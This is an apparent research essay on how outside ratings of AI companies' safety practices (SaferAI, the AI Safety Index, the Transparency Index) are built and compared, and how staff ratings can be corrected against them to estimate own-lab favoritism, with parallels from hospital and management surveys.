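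Small changes between editions are weak evidence that a lab has become safer or less safe, because the indicators and the panel also change. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C in July 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though one reviewer in the later edition thought that Anthropic had weakened safety frameworks across the industry by retreating from its promise to pause development unilaterally.

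### How SaferAI scores published frameworks

A safety framework is a company's public policy for identifying and controlling severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks these decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

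A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The team published its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

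The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet from the July 2025 Index, shows how such scores combine. One topic is risk tolerance, the most harm a company is willing to risk. Three criteria make up 80% of the topic's score. They are whether the company has defined its tolerance in words, whether it has done so at least partly in numbers, and whether it has given both the severity and the probability of harm in numbers. OpenAI scored 50%, 10% and 0% on these, an average of 20%. The other 20% of the topic's score is for explaining how the company chose its tolerance, on which OpenAI scored 0%. Its score for the topic was therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0%, or 16%. The topic counts for 35% of its area and the area for 25% of the total, so the 16% adds 1.4 percentage points to OpenAI's overall score.

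xAI scored 57% on the same topic because its framework included numbers. That made it the best of the five companies on the sheet, although SaferAI gave it the lowest overall score of the five that month. Having a number is not the same as having a safe one. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could do well by defining thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

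Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which also used 65 criteria. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored higher in October 2024, when SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents and not just its framework. The drops therefore don't show that either lab got worse.

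In the December 2025 paper, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. xAI scored 16%, and the other six companies scored between 8% and 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve frameworks would have scored only 51%.

SaferAI's criteria can change within a few months. By December, every company, including xAI, scored below 25% on risk tolerance. xAI had replaced its draft framework in August, but SaferAI had also changed its first criterion, which required a tolerance for most risks in July and for all risks by December. Either change could have lowered xAI's score. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so a new study should use those instead of the December scores, which predate the major revision of Anthropic's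 framework in February 2026.

### Ratings that cover something else

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. For the latest edition, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Companies could clarify their practices during scoring, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score was 41 out of 100, and IBM scored highest with 95, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Aigazine lists scores of 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. xAI scored 14.

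These scores don't measure safety directly, since a company can be open about an unsafe model or secretive about a safe one. They can also change quickly. Among the six companies that the team scored every year from 2023 to 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025. Some of that drop may be because the team made several indicators stricter in 2025.

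AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project, rates companies on a wider range of safety practices than SaferAI does. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. Meta's framework described threats and post-release monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's used more optional wording. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind no credit for its safety research because research papers are not part of a framework.

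In April 2026, UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority risk-management practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and that UC Berkeley called for better documentation and controls. A researcher could use such findings to check what staff believe about a specific practice, but four companies are too few to test whether two rankings agree.

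### How far the rankings agree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in all the ratings with published scores for 2025 and 2026. The table ranks these five only against one another. The Transparency Index scores Google as a whole rather than Google DeepMind.

| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
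| SaferAI, July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. In December 2025, the five companies' ranks in the AI Safety Index and SaferAI differed by 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1 places. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24), or 0.7. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders reach it.

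SaferAI's December 2025 ranking agrees more closely with the July 2026 AI Safety Index (a correlation of 0.9) than with the December 2025 Index, because Meta overtook xAI in the Index during those seven months. The closer agreement doesn't mean that the two methods had become more alike.

A single company can also change how closely two indexes agree. Seven companies appear in both the December 2025 AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and the rank correlation between the two indexes for those companies is 0.71. Leaving out xAI, which ranked fourth of the seven in one index and last in the other, raises the correlation to 0.89.

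Some of the gaps in these rankings are tiny. SaferAI put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, and Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI uses 65 criteria, so the average one carries about 1.5% of the total weight. Raising Google DeepMind's score on one such criterion from 25% to 100% would add about 1.2 points and put it ahead of Meta. It would therefore be safer to treat those two labs as tied when comparing these ratings with staff ratings.

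### Shared evidence

Some of the agreement between the Index and SaferAI comes from shared material. The Index takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence it had collected. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), another sheet from the July 2025 edition, has the same numbered criteria as SaferAI's paper. The Index's reviewers still do their own grading and don't always agree with SaferAI. In 2026 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, while SaferAI's latest scores before then had put Meta slightly ahead. However, both companies had updated their frameworks in between.

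If SaferAI overlooks a commitment, both ratings may be too low, and their agreement would make the mistake look like a confirmed finding. Averaging the two ratings also counts frameworks twice. Safety Frameworks is one of six domains in the Index, so an equally weighted average would give frameworks 1/2 + 1/12, or about 58%, of the total weight.

Removing the Safety Frameworks domain from the Index avoids this double-counting and leaves the July 2026 order of the five labs in the table unchanged. The shared evidence therefore doesn't explain their order in that edition, though it could explain part of the agreement in others.

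Other parts of the Index also use outside work. For Existential Safety, the institute builds on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Current Harms includes safety benchmarks from the Stanford center that helped create the Transparency Index. A researcher who averaged all of these ratings would therefore have fewer independent opinions than ratings.

Anthropic comes first in all six rows of the table, including the transparency row, which is based on different indicators and evidence. This agreement makes it unlikely that one group's mistake put Anthropic on top. But all the ratings reward companies for publishing information, so Anthropic could lead them by disclosing more, even if its practices were no safer than other companies'.

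### The influence of disclosure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. There is little public evidence about some important practices. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Index instead covers how they assess cybersecurity risks. The institute also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which employees see every day.

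Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses internally before release. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. How well a lab handled internal use before release would have had little effect on its grade.

Written promises are easier to find than evidence that a company keeps them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report such results. A score based only on the framework would still give xAI credit for the promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they do.

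The company survey fills in some missing information, but it also lets insiders contribute to the outside rating. In 2026, Meta and Google DeepMind used it to share details of whistleblowing policies that they had not fully published. The managers who decide how to describe a company's practices may favor it as much as other employees do. If their answers raise the lab's grade, the outside rating moves closer to the insiders' view, and favoritism looks smaller.

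Answering the survey also counts as one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, answering would be worth a tenth of a sixth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points. The answers themselves could matter much more, because they can affect grades in several domains.

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the top five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, by only 0.01. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But careful companies may be more willing to answer. xAI's fall in 2026 coincided with its first failure to respond since the first edition, but reviewers also criticized it over weak risk assessments and reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors.

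Companies can also work to raise their scores. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to improve its score with "relatively modest effort", and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. This influence is a success if a lab starts testing its models more thoroughly, but a lab that mainly rewrites its policies to match the indicators will raise its score more than its safety.

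### Disagreement among reviewers

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. If six reviewers grade a domain, a company averages 2.0 whether all six give it a C or three give it an A and three give it an F. In the second case, a different panel could easily have reached another result.

The error in these averages could be large enough to explain some of the gaps between labs. If each reviewer's overall grade for a lab typically differed by 0.7 points, the distance from a C to a B-, from what a much larger panel would give, the average of seven reviewers would have a standard error of 0.7/√7, or 0.26. If their disagreements about one lab were also unrelated to their disagreements about another, the difference between two labs would have a standard error of 0.37. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind could then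 easily be due to chance, while Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would be harder to explain that way. The institute could help readers estimate this error by publishing the spread of grades in each domain without naming reviewers, although with only seven reviewers, the spread might still reveal how someone voted.

Not every reviewer graded every domain, which makes the domains harder to compare. If the strictest reviewers graded Existential Safety, its grades would be low partly for that reason. This wouldn't change the order of the companies as long as the same reviewers graded every company.

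Because reviewers choose their own weights, they can also judge companies by different standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work, but reviewers explicitly weighed such work only in Anthropic's case. Reviewers also differed in how they treated missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation.

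SaferAI's fixed weights prevent this kind of inconsistency, and readers can check its reasoning. But its researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how much two people would disagree if they scored the same framework independently.

### The raters' own views and ties

The Future of Life Institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios noted that several reviewers share its concerns. When the 2026 results came out, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell said the race to build more capable AI had become more extreme. They may have reached these conclusions from the evidence, but experts who see the risks differently might have given higher grades.

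If reviewers were strict with every company, the differences between companies would barely change, but reviewers may be especially strict with companies that reject their view of the risks. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of advanced AI, which counted against the company in the Index. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A lab could oppose that ban and still manage its current models carefully.

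A rater's ties to a company can also raise suspicion of bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Elon Musk supported the Future of Life Institute in its early years. The institute gave Musk's company, xAI, an F in 2026, so there is no sign that his support helped xAI's grade.

SaferAI has a closer tie to G42, whose framework it helped write. It disclosed this help in the paper presenting its December 2025 ratings, where the framework came third of twelve. SaferAI might have favored a document it had worked on, but its help might also have made the framework better by SaferAI's criteria, in which case a high score would be deserved. The AI Safety Index doesn't cover G42, so it can't be used to check for favoritism here. Another team could score the framework using the same criteria, without knowing SaferAI's scores. Until that is done, a study of favoritism could leave G42 out.

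### Companies' objections

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open models. The company releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that businesses can run the models themselves and add the safety controls they need. It argued that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models reduce this risk because outsiders can examine them.

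The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder when anyone can download and change the weights. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework or didn't answer the survey. It also doesn't explain Mistral's score of 18 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, where the five developers of open models outscored the eight others on average in every domain. Because the Index doesn't publish grades for individual indicators, only its reviewers could check how much the objection matters by recalculating the scores without the indicators that are hardest for open models to meet.

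Other companies have responded in more general terms. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said its work on safety and governance would keep pace with its models' abilities. The American Bazaar quoted OpenAI as saying that it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research and continuously strengthens its protections. In these replies, neither company identified an error that a researcher could check.

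The institute is concerned that counting only published company policies could make Chinese companies look less careful than they are. American companies often make voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies pay more attention to government standards, including drafts not yet in effect. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. Reviewers had to decide how much credit a company should get for following the law, and some of Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades mostly reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own choices.

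## Setting insiders' scores against an outside rating

A researcher can use an outside rating to measure own-lab favoritism even if the raters are too strict or too generous. The measurement depends on the differences between the labs' ratings, so it is distorted if a panel rates only one company a point too low, but not if it rates every company a point too low.

### Matching the questions, the scale and the date

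Staff and outsiders should answer the same questions. For the AI Safety Index, this means showing staff the six domains with the reviewers' definitions and asking them to grade every lab in each domain. The researcher then converts the letters to numbers as the Future of Life Institute does and gives the six domains equal weight in the average. If staff answered a single question about safety, they could give most of the weight to whatever their own lab does best.

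Staff should also use the same letter grades as the reviewers, because the steps between grades are uneven. Most neighboring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. Choosing between a D- and an F for a weak company therefore changes its score about twice as much as choosing between a C and a C+.

The survey date matters because labs change. Employees who answered in December would know of roughly six months of events after the Index's June 3 evidence cutoff. Asking them to rate the labs as they were in June would help a little, but people find it hard to ignore what they have learned since. The best time to ask is between the evidence cutoff and publication, because once the grades are public, some staff may shift their ratings toward them and others may react against them.

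The researcher then subtracts the outside rating from each staff rating to get the gap, and subtracts the average gap for rivals from the gap for the respondent's own lab:

corrected gap = gap for own lab − average gap for rivals

In the rating model from the section on cross-rating surveys, the first subtraction removes a lab's standing and the second removes the staff's leniency. The corrected gap therefore estimates the own-lab effect, which can still include inside knowledge as well as favoritism.

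### An example with three labs

The first row of this table contains the real overall scores from the Summer 2026 Index. The staff ratings are invented, so they are not evidence about these companies.

| Who rates | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Index panel (real) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Anthropic staff (invented) | **3.4** | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI staff (invented) | 2.7 | **3.0** | 2.2 |
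| Google DeepMind staff (invented) | 2.8 | 2.2 | **2.9** |

Anthropic's staff give their own lab 3.4, a gap of 0.74 over the outside rating of 2.66. Their gaps for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are −0.08 and 0.29, which average 0.105. Subtracting that average from 0.74 gives a corrected gap of about 0.64.

| Staff | Gap for own lab | Average gap for rivals | Corrected gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.105 | 0.64 |
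| OpenAI | 0.72 | 0.115 | 0.61 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.89 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.083 | 0.70 |

On average, these imaginary employees rate their own lab 0.7 points higher than their ratings of rivals would predict, which is the difference between a C and a B-.

In a real survey, the researcher would calculate a corrected gap for each person and then average the gaps. This helps when people answer "don't know" for some labs. Someone who can rate only the weakest rival will seem to put their own lab far ahead, but subtracting the outside scores first accounts for that rival's weakness.

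### When the outside rating changes the answer

A researcher who only wants the average for these three labs doesn't need the Index. The staff rate their own labs 3.1 on average and rivals 2.4, and the difference is also 0.70. The Index scores cancel out, as the labs' standings did in the four-lab example, so any other set of scores, even a random one, would give the same average.

This works only if staff of every lab rate every lab and each group counts equally. If Google DeepMind's staff didn't take part, the average difference between own and rival ratings would be 0.85 for the remaining two groups, while the average corrected gap would be 0.62. The uncorrected average is higher because Google DeepMind's lower standing no longer offsets Anthropic's high standing.

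The choice of method matters a great deal for individual labs, even when everyone takes part. The last column below estimates each lab's standing from the ratings that other labs' staff give it, using the method from the section on cross-rating surveys.

| Lab | Own rating minus rivals | Corrected with the Index | From staff ratings alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
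| Google DeepMind | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The simple differences make Anthropic's staff look the most biased and Google DeepMind's the least. After correction with the Index, Google DeepMind's staff look the most biased, because they put their lab 0.4 points above its rivals while the panel put it 0.46 points below them. In the last column, OpenAI's staff look the most biased. Staff of other labs rate OpenAI and Google DeepMind almost equally, at 2.2 and 2.25, whereas the panel put OpenAI 0.27 points ahead.

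Neither correction is clearly better here. Suppose opinions that colleagues share typically shift a group's rating of a lab by 0.3 points, and the Index score for each lab has a standard error of 0.26, as in the previous section's illustration. With three labs, the estimate for one lab has a standard error of

√(2.5 × 0.3²) = 0.47 from staff ratings alone

√(1.5 × (0.3² + 0.26²)) = 0.49 with the Index

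Both errors are larger than any difference between the labs in either column, so we can't tell which lab's staff were the most biased. The evidence would be more convincing if the same lab came out as the most biased under both methods, by a wide margin.

The outside rating is essential when only one lab's staff answer. If Anthropic added these questions to a repeat of its August employee poll, it would find that employees rated their own lab 1.15 points ahead, but it would have no ratings from other labs' staff to show how much of that lead was deserved. The panel rated Anthropic about 0.52 points ahead of the other two labs, which reduces the estimate of favoritism to 0.64 points.

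An outside rating also helps to distinguish staff who overrate their own lab from staff who underrate its rivals (see the section on cross-rating surveys). Anthropic's staff rate their own lab 0.74 points higher than the panel does, and rivals about 0.1 points higher. If the staff and the panel are otherwise equally lenient, the staff are overrating Anthropic and not underrating anyone. But if their ratings of Juniper, the invented lab, showed that they were 0.4 points more lenient than the panel, they would be overrating Anthropic by only 0.34 points and underrating each rival by about 0.3. The corrected gap is 0.64 points in both cases.

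### How far another outside rating moves the estimate

The estimate for Anthropic's staff depends heavily on which outside rating we use. The next table uses the same invented staff ratings but replaces the overall outside scores with grades from single domains or scores from a year earlier.

| Outside rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Corrected gap, Anthropic staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
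| Overall, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.64 |
| Overall, July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| Risk Assessment, July 2026 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| Governance & Accountability, July 2026 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.00 |

The panel gave all three labs a C+ for risk assessment, so none of the 1.15-point lead that Anthropic's staff gave their own lab seems deserved. For governance, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, which puts Anthropic 1.15 points ahead of the other two labs' average. This matches the staff's lead, so the apparent favoritism disappears. The same staff answers can therefore suggest a strong bias or none, depending on which of the panel's grades they are compared with.

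This is a deliberately harsh test, because an overall staff rating isn't meant to match a grade for governance. A real study would ask staff to rate each domain separately and compare each rating with the Index grade for that domain. But an employee who thinks a lab's safety depends mostly on governance could sincerely give these overall ratings, and comparing them with the overall Index score would make that opinion look like loyalty.

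Using the panel's 2025 scores would lower the estimate of favoritism by 0.2 points, even though nothing about the staff had changed. The panel put Anthropic further ahead that year, so more of the lead that staff gave it would look deserved.

The letters also don't show differences between labs with the same grade. The Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI led in risk assessment in 2026, even though all three labs have the same letter. If domain letters are rounded down like the overall grades, a C+ could mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. With OpenAI ahead, the corrected gap could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 1.55. A researcher should ask the institute for the domain scores before using the letters.

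### Mistakes that can create or hide a gap

Subtracting outside ratings from staff ratings makes sense only when both use the same scale. In December 2025, SaferAI scored Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. One way to convert these scores to the staff's scale is to treat 100% as an A+, worth 4.3 points. Anthropic's lead over the average of the other two is then 0.32 points, and its staff's corrected gap is 0.83. But a company that combined the best practices from every framework SaferAI scored would have reached only 51%. If 51% counts as an A+ instead, Anthropic's lead rises to 0.63 and the corrected gap falls to 0.52. Both conversions are defensible, so it is safer to have staff use the outsiders' scale from the start.

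Researchers often compare ratings on different scales by converting each set to standard deviations from its own average. This works badly with only three labs, because favoritism widens the spread of the staff's ratings. Anthropic's staff rated their own lab 1.41 standard deviations above their average, and the panel rated it 1.29 above its own average. The difference is only 0.12, even though the staff overrate their lab by 0.64 points in the original units.

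Ranks have a similar problem. In the example, each lab's staff rank their own lab first, while the panel ranks Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, so the staff appear to be wrong by zero, one and two places respectively. Anthropic's staff look fair only because no rank is higher than first. They could give their own lab an A+ and both rivals an F without changing this result.

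Outside raters who are harsh on every lab can make insiders look more biased than they are. The panel graded the three labs D+, D+ and D on existential safety, or 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0 points. Anthropic's own staff gave it 3.4, about two letter grades above the panel's grade. That gap of 2.1 points is nearly three times the one in the original example. But the staff also rated the two rivals 1.1 points above the panel on average. Subtracting that leaves a corrected gap of 1.0, so more than half of the apparent bias is a disagreement about how strictly to grade the whole industry.

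Correction doesn't help if the panel is especially harsh on one company. Suppose the reviewers took 0.3 points off Anthropic for something they overlooked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The corrected gap for Anthropic's staff would be 0.3 points too large, and the gaps for the other two companies' staff would be 0.15 points too small. The Index's reviewers could do this without noticing, because they decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

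The outside rating also contains random error that a larger staff survey can't reduce. With the same standard error of 0.26 for each lab, the panel's estimate of Anthropic's lead over two rivals has a standard error of 0.32. Even if every Anthropic employee answered, the 95% range around 0.64 would run from about 0 to 1.3. Comparing Anthropic with all eight of the other companies in the Index would only lower the standard error to 0.28, because most of the error comes from Anthropic's own score.

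Staff may also see smaller differences among labs than the panel does. If the real differences were half as large as those in the Index, the corrected gaps would be 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.58 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff would again look the most biased. The average gap would still be 0.70, which is a good reason to treat it as the main result of a full survey.

### Hospital boards and measured quality

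The best-known comparison of insiders' opinions with an outside measure comes from hospitals. Jha and Epstein's *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010) surveyed the chairs of nonprofit American hospital boards. The researchers took quality scores for 3,410 hospitals and randomly chose 1,000, with extra hospitals from the top and bottom tenths. They received replies from 722 chairs (HealthLeaders Media, *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern*, 2009). The scores covered 19 practices in the treatment of heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, 2014).

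Barbara Olson's *Welcome to Lake Wobegon!* (2009) reports that fewer than 1% of the hospital board chairs surveyed thought their hospital did worse than a typical one on standard quality measures. Yet more than a tenth of the hospitals in the sample were in the bottom tenth of all hospitals. The Upshot's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015) reports that more than half of the chairs at low-scoring hospitals thought their hospital was above average.

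The figure of 1% is better evidence of bias than the second finding. If chairs knew nothing about quality and guessed, many at bad hospitals would guess too high, because they could hardly guess too low. But chairs of good hospitals would often guess too low, so plenty of chairs would say "worse than typical", and almost none did.

Ignorance probably still played a part. At low-performing hospitals, 66% of chairs said their board had moderate or substantial expertise in quality, against 87% at high-performing ones. However, a later survey by Jha and colleagues, answered by 132 of 171 board chairs in England, suggests that expertise isn't enough to prevent the error. The English chairs had more expertise than the American chairs and spent more of their time on quality, but they too greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed.

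An Australian version produced an even more lopsided result. Bismark, Walter and Studdert (2013), in *The role of boards in clinical governance*, adapted the American questions for board members of public health services in the state of Victoria. Of the 231 who answered the question about overall quality, 225 said their service was at least as good as the typical one, six didn't know, and none said it was worse. Duckett, in *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?*, calls this a "mathematical impossibility", which is slightly too strong. Most services could be about equally good, with the few bad ones among those whose members didn't know or didn't reply. But that is very unlikely, because members of 82 of the 85 boards took part.

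Only half of the Victorian boards compared their service's quality with outside measures, and Bismark and colleagues think this may partly explain the boards' optimism. Duckett similarly blames the poor information boards receive from management, and describes about 70 additional indicators to include in their reports.

Lab employees, too, may not know how outsiders rate their company. A survey could ask them to give their own grade and predict the panel's. An employee who gives their lab 3.4 and predicts 2.7 knows the panel is more critical than they are, but disagrees with it. One who gives 3.4 and also predicts 3.4 may not have seen the panel's criticism, and might change their rating after reading it.

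Insiders and outsiders may also be measuring different things. Medical Xpress' *Health system execs tend to rate their organizations as 'high performing,'* (2021) describes a study in which RAND Corporation researchers interviewed 138 executives from 24 American health systems. They classified each system as low, medium or high performing, first from the interviews and then from clinical measures such as cancer screening and diabetes treatment. The two classifications agreed for only 10 of the 24 systems, and random classifications would have agreed for about eight if each level had been equally common.

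The clinical measures were often less favorable than the executives' views. But executives whose views matched the measures had mostly based their assessments on clinical quality, cost and reliability, while others considered a wider range of factors. An executive who counts staff morale or access to care as performance could therefore be right about the organization and still disagree with the clinical measures. This explanation applies less to the American chairs, because their question referred specifically to standard quality measures.

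These hospital studies show which way insiders err and how common the error is, but none gives a figure in points that would carry over to labs. Their question is also about a "typical" hospital, which works when there are thousands of hospitals. With nine AI companies, one respondent might think of Google DeepMind as typical and another of xAI, so naming each lab is better.

### Managers' scores and firms' performance

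The World Management Survey, which Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues began in the early 2000s, compares insiders' opinions with an outside score and later results. Interviewers spend about 45 minutes on the phone with a middle manager, such as the head of a factory, discussing how the firm operates. They then score the firm from 1 to 5 on each of 18 practices, including how it tracks production, sets targets and promotes people.

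Bloom (2023) calls the interviews "double-blind". The interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing, and nobody tells the managers in advance that they will be scored. Most questions are open-ended, so managers have a harder time guessing which answer would look good. Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) argue in *World Management Survey at 18* that having independent interviewers choose the scores also reduces the influence of managers' moods and of differences in how they understand a question.

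Firms that interviewers score higher tend to be more productive and more profitable and to grow faster. In an experiment that Scur and colleagues describe, some Indian textile manufacturers received help from management consultants, and an improvement of one standard deviation in management practices raised productivity by about 10%. But the scores are far from exact. When a second interviewer spoke to another plant manager at each of 222 firms, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.51, partly because plants within a firm really do differ.

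Bloom, Van Reenen and colleagues also asked managers to rate their own firm's management from 1 to 10. Most rated it well above average, but their ratings had little relation to the interviewers' scores or to the firm's productivity. PEDL (2017), a research program on businesses in poorer countries, concludes that managers "appear to be ignorant of their own firm's management quality", or don't know what good management involves, or both.

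The two scales differ, so a researcher can't subtract an interviewer's 3 out of 5 from a manager's 7 out of 10 and call the result favoritism. A correlation avoids this problem, but it can't detect inflation that all managers share. If every manager added two points to an otherwise accurate rating, the correlation with performance would stay the same. A low correlation shows that managers can't tell well-run firms from badly run ones, while the hospital surveys show that insiders' ratings are too high. Three labs, or even nine, are too few to estimate such a correlation with any confidence.

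The interviewers may also miss something that managers know. Scur and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out innovation, pricing and marketing, among other things. A manager who rates a firm highly for its inventions might be right, although any large benefit from those inventions should still appear in the firm's results.

Insiders seem to do better when they describe specific practices. The US Census Bureau sent a questionnaire based on the survey to more than 40,000 manufacturing plants. Answering was mandatory, and 85% replied. Nobody interviewed the managers or corrected their answers, but scores based on those answers still rose with productivity and profits. Managers can apparently be poor judges of how good their firm is and still describe its practices fairly well. This is another reason to ask insiders at AI labs about specific practices, such as how long outside testers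 had access to a model, alongside any overall rating.

A research team could also interview lab employees in the same way and score the answers itself. At the $300 to $500 per interview that Scur and colleagues report, 40 interviews at each of three labs would cost $36,000 to $60,000, and safety specialists might charge more than the business students who usually do this work. The interviewers would know the reputation of a company like OpenAI. A second team could score transcripts with the companies' names removed, although it might still recognize some of the companies. Staff could also leave out embarrassing facts, but they would have to describe what happened at their lab rather than grade it.

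## Separating favoritism from inside knowledge and self-selection

Suppose a survey finds an own-lab effect of one point at Lab A. The staff could reply that they know the lab better than outsiders do, or that they joined it because it was the safest. If either is true, a regulator who subtracted that point from their rating would make the rating less accurate.

Neither cross-ratings nor outside ratings can settle this, but inside knowledge, self-selection and favoritism predict different results in other tests.

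| Test | Inside knowledge | Self-selection | Own-lab favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast events at every lab | Forecasts are more accurate for their own lab | Forecasts are too rosy if staff overestimated the lab when they chose it | Forecasts are too rosy for their own lab |
| Informed outsiders rate the lab | They agree with staff | They agree if staff chose well | They give a lower rating |
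| Everyone reads the same file on each lab | Own-lab effect shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| People rate the lab before and after joining | Rating rises or falls after joining | Rating is already high before joining | Rating rises after joining |
| People rate the lab after leaving | Little change | Little change | Rating falls |

All three explanations can be partly true, so a real study would probably find a mixture of these results.

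### Forecasts that events can check

In an outcome test, researchers collect forecasts and later compare them with what happened. Staff at every lab would estimate the probability of dated events at every lab, such as "Lab A will miss its March 31 deadline for publishing a safety report". Each question needs a public source that will settle it. Researchers must also decide in advance which answer is good news. For example, a delayed release could reflect caution or poor planning, so the question should specify the reason for the delay.

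Suppose the researchers ask about five bad events at Lab A, and two of them happen. The last three columns of the table show what Lab A's staff might forecast if they were better informed than outsiders, loyal, or both. Loyalty lowers every forecast by ten percentage points.

| Event at Lab A | Happened? | Other labs' staff | Own staff: informed | Own staff: loyal | Own staff: both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
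| Misses a deadline for a safety report | No | 30% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Reports a security breach | No | 50% | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| Drops a published commitment | No | 40% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Releases a model before outside testers finish | Yes | 50% | 75% | 40% | 65% |
| Withdraws a model over a safety problem | Yes | 30% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| **Average forecast** | 40% happened | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
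| **Average squared error** | | 0.248 | 0.052 | 0.258 | 0.062 |

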